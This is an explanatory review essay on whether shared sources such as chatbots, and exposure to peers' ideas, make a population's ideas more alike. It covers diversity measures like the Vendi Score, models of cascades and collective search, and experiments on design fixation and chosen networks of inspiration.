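# Does exposure to common sources make a population's ideas more alike?

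## What it means for ideas to become more alike, and how it is measured

People take many of their ideas from shared sources, such as textbook examples, colleagues, journals, patents and, more recently, chatbots. A good source tends to improve the work of each person who consults it, but if many people consult the same one, their ideas may become more alike. Collective diversity is how different the ideas in a whole population are from one another, and homogenisation is a fall in collective diversity from a stated baseline.

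In one experiment, participants had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, some with ChatGPT and some without. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School later compared the ideas. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped in concept, and that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". None of the ideas from people who worked without AI overlapped.

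The castle may still have been a good idea. Diversity is a property of the whole pool of ideas, so a judge who reads one proposal at a time can rate its originality without learning that eight other people submitted the same one. Suppose ten people working alone would produce ten different toy ideas, which a judge rates between 2 and 8 out of 10, with an average of 5. If a chatbot instead gives all ten people the same idea, rated 7, the average rises by two points and most of them do better than they would have alone, but the pool shrinks from ten ideas to one.

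Psychologists also have a score that depends on both the idea and the pool. It counts an idea as original if few people in a reference group had it, so the same castle becomes less original each time somebody else thinks of it. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) therefore treats sources of inspiration as congestible resources, economists' term for things like roads, which serve each user less well as more people use them.

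The nine castle-builders never saw one another's answers. Their ideas were alike partly because all nine drew on a common source, meaning one body of material that many people consult separately. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, Meincke explains that repeated requests to one model return ideas that "all come from the same underlying distribution". The participants also typed similar prompts, which accounts for some of the likeness.

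Ideas can also become more alike through peer exposure, when members of a group see each other's ideas. For example, someone puts a castle on the whiteboard, the next person adds a moat, and soon everyone is designing castles. This requires no outside source, and the similarity can build on itself because each person who borrows an idea becomes someone else others can borrow it from. The effect of a common source depends on how varied its output is and how many people use it. The effect of peer exposure also depends on who sees whose ideas, and how early. Many real cases combine the two, as when inventors add their own work to a patent database and then all search it.

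Contact between groups further complicates the meaning of "diversity", because it can increase the variety within each group while making the groups more alike. Suppose two villages that have never met each have ten folk tales unknown to the other. A road opens, and within a generation everyone in both villages knows all twenty. Each villager knows twice as many tales as before, both villages have the same tales, and the total is still twenty. Ecologists separate these quantities for species, multiplying the average variety at one site by a factor for how much the sites differ. For the villages, this gives 10 × 2 = 20 before the road and 20 × 1 = 20 after it. If people then stop telling five of the tales because they seem dull beside the new ones, each villager still knows fifteen tales, five more than their grandparents did, but the region has lost a quarter of its tales.

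In *The Fate of Culture*, an essay on globalisation, the economist Tyler Cowen calls the two quantities "within" and "across" variety and argues that they often move in opposite directions when societies trade. *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), a review of his book on the subject, objects that he never defines cultural diversity. This matters because in the village example both quantities move as Cowen describes whether the region keeps all its tales or loses five. A similar pattern can appear in brainstorming. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents (language models that exchange messages) write research proposals. They concluded that the range of ideas in a single discussion can widen as it goes on while the range across many separate discussions narrows.

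### Measuring the variety of a pool

The simplest measure is the chance that two people, picked at random, hold different ideas. Suppose six out of ten people think of the castle and the other four each think of a different toy. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick a first person and then a second, and in 6 × 5 = 30 of them both people thought of the castle. The chance that the two differ is 1 − 30/90, or 0.67. If all ten had different ideas, it would be 1.0.

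This requires first deciding which ideas count as the same, which can be hard. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked for hypotheses about why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing the stars, and another that aliens are draining their energy. An AI model proposed a sheet of dark matter that bends the starlight away, then a living sheet of dark-matter organisms that feeds on the light, then a living wave of dark matter that wraps each star in a shell. The model's three hypotheses could be counted as one idea or as three.

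Embeddings turn the yes-or-no decision into a matter of degree. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that a trained model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and compare two texts by the angle between their arrows. The usual score, cosine similarity, is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The average over all pairs in the pool (45 pairs for ten people) is its pairwise similarity, and 1 minus that average is a measure of diversity. Nguyen and colleagues define collective diversity as average unlikeness in this sense, which also gives them a formula for how it changes as more people adopt an AI tool. If likeness is all or nothing, their definition reduces to the chance that two randomly drawn items differ.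 (Their version allows the same item to come up twice, so the ten toys would score 0.60 instead of 0.67. In a large pool the difference vanishes.)

The average difference between pairs changes little when an already varied pool gains more ideas. With 50 equally common and wholly different ideas in a large population, two people differ 98% of the time, and doubling the number of ideas to 100 raises this only to 99%. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without this defect, the effective number of ideas. A pool with a score of 4 is as varied as four items that have nothing in common.

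To compute the score, one writes the similarity of every pair of items in a square table, with 1s down the diagonal, and divides every entry by the number of items. One then finds the table's eigenvalues, which split the table into independent patterns and give the share of the whole that each pattern accounts for. These shares add up to 1, and their Shannon entropy is higher the more even they are. The score is the exponential of that entropy, exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues.

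This is easy to do by hand for the ten toy inventors. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that when different types of item are completely unlike, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares of each type. Here they are 0.6 for the castle and 0.1 for each of the other four toys. The entropy is therefore 1.23, and the Vendi Score is e to the power 1.23, or 3.4. The table compares this pool with others, again assuming that different ideas have nothing in common.

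| Ideas of ten people | Number of different ideas | Chance that two people differ | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Five ideas, two people each | 5 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Six share one idea, four have their own | 5 | 0.67 | 3.4 |
| Two ideas, five people each | 2 | 0.56 | 2 |
| All the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Vendi Score also reflects how features combine, which the average likeness between pairs can miss. Suppose each story is set in a lighthouse or a market and ends in a wedding or a funeral, and two stories are half alike if they share one of these features. One pool of four stories has two lighthouse weddings and two market funerals. Another has one story of each combination. The average likeness between pairs is one third in both pools, but the Vendi Score is 2.0 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

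This measure doesn't account for quality. Ten pieces of unrelated nonsense would get a 10, so Friedman and Dieng recommend measuring quality separately. An effective number also doesn't show how common each idea is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a value near two can come from two equally common ideas or from one dominant idea and many rare ones, and only each idea's share of the pool distinguishes the two cases.

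The Vendi Score matched human judgments of variety slightly better than average pairwise distance when Chen and colleagues had five experts compare sets of research proposals. It agreed with the experts in 87% of comparisons, against 81% for average pairwise distance. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, found a larger gap. They assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one known respect at a time (the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics lay) and checked whether each of 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. They advise against average pairwise distance, the most common measure in the field, because on real text its agreement with the true order was roughly half what it had been on simulated data, and the Vendi Score and several other measures did better. However, average pairwise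 distance did noticeably better with one of the other embedding models they tried. Results from a single embedding should therefore be checked with a second, and the size of an effect is hard to compare across embeddings.

### Wording and meaning

Older measures count the words, or short runs of words, that texts have in common. They detect stock phrases well, but *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that they often miss overlap in concept. Among the dark-matter hypotheses, for example, a sheet that feeds on starlight and a wave that wraps stars in shells share most of an idea but few words. These measures can also make different ideas look alike, since "time is money" and "time is a thief" share at least half their words but make different points.

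Embeddings capture meaning better, but they also respond to topic, format and tone. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at AI answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. The typical cosine similarity between these answers was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Much of a 0.7 score comes from both texts answering the same question, but someone who compared it only with 0.11 might mistake it for strong evidence of copying.

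### Why a baseline is necessary

People who answer the same question overlap even without a shared source. In the data that Azad and Baten used, 109 people working unaided gave 604 alternative uses for a shoe, with only 532 distinct wordings. Some prompts leave almost no room for variation, and many people will complete "as busy as a ..." in the same way. So a claim of homogenisation needs a comparison with what people would have produced on the same task without the shared source. People in the comparison group still have language, schooling and old metaphors in common, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding one more source.

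Azad and Baten divide the diversity of a model's output by the diversity of unaided people's answers. On their likeness scale from 0 to 1, smartphone slogans written by people averaged 0.60, and slogans from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.93. The model's slogans had about 18% of the human variety. Short stories by different people already scored about 0.69, so a score that is ordinary for stories would be a sign of narrowing in slogans.

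The ratio depends heavily on what is compared. GPT-5.4's stories had 37% of the human variety when Azad and Baten compared full texts and 51% when they compared one-sentence plot summaries, which suggests that some of the similarity was in the prose and much of it was in the plots. For unusual uses of everyday objects, the ratio for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 65% to 94% when answers were compared only on whether they named the same underlying use. But when repetition is rare, a model can repeat uses much more often than people do and still have a ratio near 100%. If people repeated a use in 2% of pairs and a model did so in 8%, the ratio would still be 94%.

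Researchers disagree on the right baseline. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) identifies the human comparison as the main difference between study designs, and the choice of comparison is central to a dispute over whether AI models give the same answers as one another. Diversity can also be so low at baseline that it has little room to fall. One of the brainstorming experiments that Meincke and his colleagues reanalysed showed no clear drop in diversity with ChatGPT, and they suspected that the task was too constrained for answers to vary much even without it.

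### When variety is worth having

For a toy company that will make only one toy, the best idea in the pool matters far more than the average. In the example of the ten inventors, the chatbot raised the average from 5 to 7 but lowered the best from 8 to 7. Variety also supplies material for new combinations. Ten different ideas can be paired in 45 ways, which is impossible if all ten are the same. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, regard recombination as a far greater source of innovation than small improvements or luck. They add that a varied population can adapt when circumstances change, though until then some of its variants must do worse than the best one.

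They also note that people with little knowledge in common find it hard to communicate or to agree on goals. In their model, a person who learns only one field can learn it in depth but may share no knowledge with anyone else. If everyone learns every field, they understand each other but know little about each field.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that whether likeness is a problem depends on the task. Answers to a sum should all be the same, though different ways of reaching the answer may still be useful. In essays, likeness can be good or bad. A class benefits when its weakest arguments become as coherent as the rest, but it has probably lost something if everyone argues for the same thesis. A single score for likeness would mix these two changes. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) instead measures the spread of five structural features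 of essays separately, to test whether the type of prompt given to the AI narrows some features more than others.

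## Formal models of imitation, search and diffusion

People who study the spread of ideas have usually followed one idea at a time. The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the standard account in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which drew on cases such as Iowa farmers' switch to hybrid corn. A few adventurous people try a new thing first, most others wait until they hear about it from earlier users, and some hold out for years. The number of users therefore grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

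Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, turned this pattern into an equation and tested it on sales of eleven kinds of durable goods. If F is the share of the population that has adopted a product, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

Here 1 − F is the share of people who have not yet adopted, and p + qF is the rate at which they adopt. Suppose p is 0.02 a year and q is 0.4. At launch there are no owners to imitate, and 2% of the population buys each year. Once half the population owns the product, the rate among the rest is 22%, so 11% of the population buys each year. At 90% ownership the rate is 38%, but only 10% of people are left to buy, so sales fall below 4% of the population a year.

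*The Bass Model*, a technical note on marketing, calls p the coefficient of external influence and q the coefficient of internal influence. These correspond roughly to a common source, such as an advertisement, and peer exposure. But F, the fraction of potential adopters who have adopted, eventually approaches 1 whichever influence is stronger. The equation also has no term for what people give up, so it cannot distinguish a refrigerator, which usually replaces an icebox, from a new folk tale, which a villager may tell alongside the old ones. And because it assumes the product already exists, it cannot show whether people are inventing a wider or narrower range of things.

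A model of variety has to follow several ideas at once. In the simplest kind, everyone copies a random person in each round, regardless of the quality of that person's idea. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) describes this kind of model as a baseline. Some ideas disappear because, by chance, nobody copies them. If people can also pick themselves, the chance that two people hold different ideas is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round, where N is the number of people. If ten people start with ten different ideas, any two of them have a 35% chance of holding different ideas after ten rounds. For a hundred people who start with a hundred ideas, the figure is 90%. Copying can therefore reduce variety even if no idea is better than another and nobody cares what is popular.

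### Following other people's choices

People often copy because they think others know something they don't. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and independent work by the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed how this sensible habit can lead a whole population to the wrong choice. An informational cascade begins when a person does best to copy earlier people's choices, regardless of his or her own information.

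Suppose farmers choose in turn between red seed and blue seed, and red is better. Each farmer first runs a small private trial, which points to the better seed two times in three. Farmers can see what earlier farmers planted but not their trial results, and a farmer whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

Ann chooses first and follows her trial. Bob can infer her result from what she planted. If his own trial agrees with hers, he plants the same seed, and if it disagrees he flips the coin. There is a 4/9 chance that both trials point to red, and a further 1/9 chance that Ann's points to red, Bob's points to blue and the coin lands on red. The chance that both plant red is therefore 5/9. By the same reasoning, the chance that both plant blue is 2/9, which leaves a 2/9 chance that they plant different seeds.

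Carol chooses next. If Ann and Bob both planted red, their choices favour red by odds of 5 to 2. Even if her own trial points to blue, it favours blue by only 2 to 1, so she still plants red. Dan, the next farmer, therefore can't learn anything about her trial from her choice, and he is in the same position she was in. He plants red too, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob planted different colours, their choices cancel out and Carol is in the same position as Ann was.

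Each pair of farmers who start afresh is thus two and a half times as likely to begin a correct cascade as a wrong one. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is 2/7, or 29%, and after ten farmers fewer than one queue in a thousand is still without a cascade. The last farmer in a queue of a thousand is right 71% of the time, hardly more often than Ann, who is right 67% of the time on her own. If 101 farmers had instead pinned their trial results to a barn door, the majority of the results would have pointed to the better seed more than 99.9% of the time.

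The farmers' fields all look the same, but their private evidence still varies. This makes a cascade fragile, because the whole queue may be relying on two small trials, and one good public test can overturn it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch proposed this as a reason fashions and customs that seem firmly established can change abruptly.

Such a theory is hard to check against real fashions, because we can't rerun history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running eight histories side by side. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people, most of them recruits from a site for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Visitors in an independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned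 other visitors to eight separate "worlds". Download counts in each world started at zero, and visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than in the independent group. But different songs became hits in different worlds, and a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. A song's popularity in the independent group, which the researchers used as a measure of its quality, only roughly predicted its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Visitors' choices became more alike within each world and less alike between worlds, the reverse of what happened to the two villages when the road opened.

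Those results held in an experiment that showed the songs in a grid, in random order. In another experiment, the website listed them from most to least downloaded, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Salganik and colleagues attributed this to stronger social influence. Some of the increase may have occurred because people try whatever is at the top of a list, so the experiment doesn't show how much they relied on other people's judgment.

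Music Lab supports the general claim that seeing other people's choices can make a population more uniform around a partly arbitrary favourite. It is not a close test of the cascade model, because listeners could judge each song for themselves and there was no single right answer. The set of 48 songs was also fixed, so nobody could write a new one in response to which songs were doing well.

### Searching for better solutions

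Copying has another drawback when people are trying to improve on what exists, since they may copy when they could be experimenting. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, trying things of unknown value, from exploitation, using and refining what already works. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its own results tends to do more and more of it, and can become highly skilled at an inferior practice.

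In March's model, the common source is the organisation's "code", which stands for its rules, manuals and received opinions. Reality is a list of yes-or-no facts. Employees start with different beliefs about these facts, some of them wrong, and in each period they adopt some of the beliefs in the code. The organisation meanwhile revises the code to match the employees whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. If employees learn slowly, those with unusual but correct beliefs keep them long enough for the organisation to add them to the code. If they learn fast, everyone soon agrees with the code, including its mistakes, and the organisation has no better beliefs left to learn from. March also found that moderate staff turnover helps, because although newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, less of what they know is already in the code.

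In David Lazer and Allan Friedman's (2007) model, people copy one another directly. The model depends on the shape of the problem they are solving. Suppose, for example, that three new parts for a cart work well only in combination. A cart with none of them scores 6, with one it scores 4, with two 5 and with all three 9. Someone who starts at 6, changes one part at a time and keeps only improvements will never reach 9. Researchers call this kind of problem a rugged landscape because they picture the scores as heights, with good solutions as peaks separated by valleys.

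Maya's cart has none of the new parts and Tom's has two. If Tom can see Maya's cart, he copies it because it scores higher, and both of them are stuck at 6. If he can't see it, he changes one part at random each day, with a one-in-three chance each time of adding the missing part. Suppose he gets five tries before he hears about Maya's cart. The chance that he reaches 9 by then is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, and if he does, Maya can copy him.

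Lazer and Friedman simulated 100 people, each with a solution made up of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on five of the others, which made the landscape of possible solutions rugged. In every round, each person looked at the solutions of their neighbours in the network and copied the best one in full if it was better than their own. Otherwise, they changed one of their own choices at random and kept the change if it improved their solution.

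When everyone can see everyone else, almost the whole group adopts the best starting solution in the first round. The average score jumps, but all 100 people are then refining the same solution, and they get stuck once no small change improves it. When people stand in a line and see only their immediate neighbours, a good solution spreads one person at a time, so people further along can keep working on different solutions. The average score rises more slowly but usually ends up higher.

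The line delays the loss of variety but does not prevent it. Anyone whose neighbour has a better solution copies it, so everyone's solution ends up equally good and usually the same. The delay matters because it lets the group climb more hills before settling on one. If each of the 20 choices could be improved separately, there would be only one hill, and the delay would waste time.

### Scientists who share their evidence

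Tom could see at once that Maya's cart was better than his, but scientists usually have to run trials to find out how good an approach is, and the results can be misleading. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers who can use either a familiar treatment or a new one. Their confidence that the new treatment is better starts at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour it try it. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

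If the four share these results, their confidence falls to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All of them now use the old treatment, whose value they already know, so they gather no more evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would still have been 56% confident and would have kept testing. The farmers could have avoided their mistake by posting their trial results, but sharing results led these researchers to end their trials.

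Zollman simulated groups of different sizes, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers in a ring, who heard only from the person on either side, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from one another, but took much longer. He then tried every network of three to six people and found the same trade-off. In groups of six, about four times as many researchers switched treatments after disappointing results in the fully connected network as in the most reliable one.

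Philosophers of science call this the Zollman effect. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the effect occurs only when the right answer is very hard to see. In Zollman's simulations, the familiar treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. The simulated researchers knew that the new one worked either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, but not which. A researcher who tries it on 1,000 patients can expect 501 successes if it is better and 499 if it is worse, but luck typically moves the count by about 16. In the 2017 rerun, with groups of ten, the benefit of the ring was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it had vanished at 52.5%.

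Larger groups also had less to gain from sparse connections, because they collected more evidence. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The fully connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977, and few researchers would accept a wait about 100 times as long to remove a risk of less than 1%.

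Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that keeping researchers apart is a strange remedy, because it withholds data where data are scarce. A field could instead demand more evidence before it drops a treatment, or rely on a few stubborn people to keep testing it. They discuss a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. When researchers did this often enough, fully connected groups did better than rings. That advantage also faded when the difference between the options was easy to detect.

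### Keeping variety for long enough

Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that isolation is often useful, but they accept that a community has to pursue more than one approach for a while. Keeping several approaches long enough to test them before converging is called transient diversity. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) argue that anything that prolongs it will improve the solution a group finally agrees on. They reviewed several families of models, including the ones that March, Lazer and Friedman, and Zollman used.

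Groups can prolong variety through sparse networks, but also by starting with a wider range of solutions, using different search methods, or meeting only occasionally. Apparent faults can help too. In one model of a rugged landscape, people who copied a solution got some of its elements wrong and kept their own versions of those. The group's final solution improved as these errors became more common, up to the highest rate tested, one element in two. Stubbornness and mild distrust of outsiders had similar benefits in other models. Strong distrust did not, because people then ignored useful evidence and could remain divided.

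Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms that preserve diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that is already successful. The benefits of these mechanisms also don't simply add up. Smaldino and colleagues note that once a group has one source of variety, a well-connected network may serve it better than a sparse one. It can also be hard to tell which feature of a model produces the benefit. *Tolerance to failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity* describes a simulation in which a mixture of learning strategies did not by itself bring the expected benefit. Earlier results that seemed to show this benefit may have been due to moderate non-conformity.

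The agreement among so many models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share assumptions. Smaldino and colleagues list four: the problem is well defined, it is too hard for one person, everyone agrees on which solutions are better, and everyone wants the group to succeed. Experiments with real groups have given mixed results, partly because people don't always copy the best solution they can see.

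### Which assumptions do the work

Much of the harm in Lazer and Friedman's model comes from people copying the best solution they can see, which leads everyone to similar solutions. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a random solution from among those better than their own could outperform groups in which everyone copied the best. Smaldino and colleagues describe another rule that worked well on complex problems, in which people look at a few others, copy a solution only if most of them share it, and otherwise search alone. Under this rule, one person's lucky early solution can't spread to the whole group in a single round.

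The ruggedness of the problem matters just as much. If each new part improved the cart by itself, with scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9, Maya would copy Tom's two parts and both would soon add the third. Most real problems probably lie between this and the original cart, and people may not know which kind they face until they have searched for a while.

Exploring must also require some sacrifice. A doctor who continues to test a treatment that looks inferior is, as far as she can tell, giving her patients worse care, while the whole profession benefits from what she learns. This gives each doctor a reason to leave the testing to someone else. Tom abandons his own design when he copies Maya's cart. If he could build the copy and keep working on his own cart too, seeing hers would do him no harm.

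Every solution in these models, including the cart, has the same score however many people build it. This assumption suits a medical treatment, which is no less effective when every doctor uses it, but it suits a toy company's pool of ideas much less well, because a second copy of the castle adds little to the pool.

Finally, the set of options is fixed before anyone starts to search. The farmers have two seeds, Music Lab had 48 songs, and the 20 yes-or-no choices in Lazer and Friedman's model allow 1,048,576 solutions. People in that model can discover a solution that nobody has tried, but they can't add a 21st choice. They also can't combine parts of different neighbours' solutions, because they copy solutions whole.

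Derex and Mesoudi review models in which people can combine what they learn from different groups. Contact has a benefit in these models that it lacks in the search models, because two groups that developed separately may each hold half of something new. Too much contact still does harm, because groups that have become alike have less to combine. Too little contact can not only slow progress but also cause a population to lose skills it already has. In a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, learners try to match the most skilled person of the previous generation, and most fall short. Among 100 learners, a few are likely to do better than that person, but among 20 there may be none, and the skill declines. Henrich used this to explain the apparent loss of bone tools and warm clothing in prehistoric Tasmania after it was cut off from the Australian mainland.

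Even in these richer models, people mostly learn, lose or combine things that somebody already has. Someone who sees Maya's cart might instead think of adding a sail, or might struggle to imagine a cart with any other kind of wheel.

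## Laboratory experiments on seeing other people's ideas

Psychologists use the term fixation for the tendency to reuse features of an example even when trying to be original. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to design things such as a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Some of them first saw a picture of an existing design. They were more likely than the others to use its features, including ones that worked badly and ones that the instructions told them to avoid. They also tended to leave out what the example left out, such as an overflow device on the measuring cup.

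These designers may have copied because good solutions to a practical problem are hard to find. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, therefore used tasks with no right answer. They asked 94 students to draw new toys and creatures that might live on a planet like Earth, with 20 minutes for each task. About half the students first looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and the example toys all involved a ball, electronics and a lot of exercise.

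The students who saw the examples drew as many designs as the others, about three per task. But 37% of their creatures had tails, compared with 15% in the other group, and 31% of their toys used a ball, compared with 11%. Two of the six features, four legs and electronics, were not clearly more common.

People can copy an example without their ideas becoming more alike overall. If 15% of creatures have tails, there is about a one-in-four chance that only one of two creatures picked at random has a tail. If 37% have tails, the chance is almost one in two. The rise from 15% to 37% therefore made the creatures more varied on this feature, and they would have become less varied than before only if more than 85% had tails. Smith and colleagues compared the drawings with the examples but not with one another, so their results show that people copy, but not how much copying reduces variety across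 all the drawings.

The effect lasted at least 23 minutes. In a second experiment, the examples' features were 23 percentage points more common in the creatures of students who had just seen the examples than in those of students who had seen none. After a delay filled with another task, the gap was 16 points, but this decline could easily be due to chance.

A third experiment, with four groups of 20 students, tested whether students were copying because they thought the researchers wanted them to. On average, the three features appeared in 16% of creatures when students saw no examples and in 25% when they saw examples without further instructions. When the researchers warned students that examples restrict creativity and asked for ideas as different from the examples as possible, the figure was 33%. When they asked for similar ideas, it was 44%, so the students given no further instructions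 had probably not been trying to imitate the examples. With such small groups, the difference between 25% and 33% may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the warning reduced copying.

People can also pick up a theme from the examples they see. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999), the examples' shared features all suggested hostility, and participants gave their own creations hostile features that none of the examples had. Counting copied parts would miss this kind of influence.

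Other warnings have worked better. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, taught teams of master's students about fixation, and the teams then copied fewer features when they worked on Jansson and Smith's problems. The wording of a warning may matter too. In another experiment, people who had to avoid specific common examples became more fixated, while people who had to avoid the general category produced twice as many creative ideas. These results are hard to compare because the experiments differ in many ways. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 studies with a similar approach, lists 14 variables that researchers manipulated and describes great variety in both methods and results.

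In *Fixation or inspiration?*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. Seeing examples led people to copy more and to produce ideas in fewer categories, but those ideas were more novel. Solution quality was also higher when people copied more. The benefits were greatest when people saw a single, uncommon example. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example encourages people to search one remote part of a problem in depth instead of moving between different parts.

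Seeing the same unusual example could make each person's design more original but the group's designs less varied. Suppose a hundred people are designing a coffee cup, and each sees one strange example. If the examples are all different, each person may explore only one kind of design, but the group will explore a hundred. If everyone sees the same example, each design may be more unusual than a cup with an ordinary lid, but all hundred will be of the same kind.

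Fixation is also not the only possible explanation for fewer categories. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* considers the simpler possibility that examples use up some of the available solutions. A designer who has just seen a screw-top lid and doesn't want to repeat it has one fewer obvious solution to submit.

### How other people's ideas can help

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, expected people to build on one another's suggestions. But in a meeting, people also have to wait their turn to speak, and they may worry about looking foolish or leave the work to others. So researchers studying the effect of the ideas themselves often have people work alone and show them other people's ideas in writing.

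One theory is that seeing other people's ideas might help by changing what a person retrieves from memory. *Toward Collaborative Ideation at Scale* (Siangliulue, Arnold and colleagues, 2015) describes a model in which a person first retrieves knowledge and then makes ideas out of it. Someone listing uses for a brick alone may keep retrieving heavy things, and write down a doorstop, a paperweight and an anchor. If she then reads that somebody would grind the brick into pigment, she may start to think of it as a material, and add face paint or a surface for a tennis court.

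Memory may also explain fixation. Smith and colleagues compare their examples to the hints in a well-known type of memory experiment, in which people who are given some words from a list they are trying to recall remember fewer of the others, apparently because the hints keep coming to mind and get in the way. So the pigment idea may make face paint easier to think of and an anchor harder. That helps someone who has already written down the anchor, but is less clearly helpful to someone who hasn't started. The students who drew creatures saw their examples before they had drawn anything, whereas people in brainstorming experiments often list their own ideas first.

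### Choosing whom to follow

Outside the laboratory, people usually choose their own sources of inspiration. In *Creativity in temporal social networks*, Baten, Bagley and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of this choice with 288 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. In each of five rounds, participants listed unusual uses for a different everyday object.

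In each of six trials, the researchers recorded the ideas of six people who worked alone, and then another 36 people acted as followers. In every round, the followers wrote down their own ideas for three minutes, saw the ideas of two of the six, and had three more minutes to add to their lists. Half the followers kept the same two people throughout. The other half could change whom they followed after each round, once they had seen and rated the ideas of all six. A further 36 people, in total across the six trials, worked alone for six minutes a round.

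Neither the other followers nor the six people they followed saw a follower's ideas. In effect, each trial had six small common sources, and followers in the self-chosen networks chose which to use.

These followers moved towards the most original sources. On average, they replaced one of their two sources after the first round and far fewer in later rounds. They couldn't see how many followers anyone had, but the rarity of a person's ideas and the ratings for novelty together explained about 72% of the variation in popularity. By the last round, almost one pair of followers in five had the same two sources, compared with the one in fifteen expected if they had chosen from the six at random. Unusual ideas also attracted attention in the experiments on writing advertising taglines and stories in *Generation and influence of eccentric ideas on social networks*, where posts received more likes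 when they were further from the average of what a person's contacts had posted.

Followers who saw the ideas of at least one popular person generally did better in the second half of the round than those who saw none. Their ideas covered a wider range, and other people rated them as more novel. Popular people's ideas overlapped less with what the followers had already written, which fits the theory that an unexpected idea prompts new associations. But seeing those ideas may not have caused all of the difference, because people who are good at recognizing original ideas may both choose better sources and have better ideas of their own.

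An idea counted as rare if no more than two of the 36 followers in a trial had it. People who followed one popular person clearly had more rare ideas than those who followed none, but people who followed two did not. This may be because they thought of the same ideas as each other, and an idea stopped being rare when a third person had it. Followers who could choose their sources had about as many rare ideas overall as those who couldn't, and both groups had more than people who worked alone.

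Baten and colleagues then used word embeddings to compare the lists of each pair of followers. In the self-chosen networks, the lists of pairs who followed the same two people became more alike from round to round, while those of pairs with one or no source in common did not. By the fifth round, the lists of pairs with the same two sources were about 0.3 standard deviations closer than those of pairs with no source in common, a small to moderate difference. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this difference because it treats the 918 pairs as independent, although they came from only 108 people.

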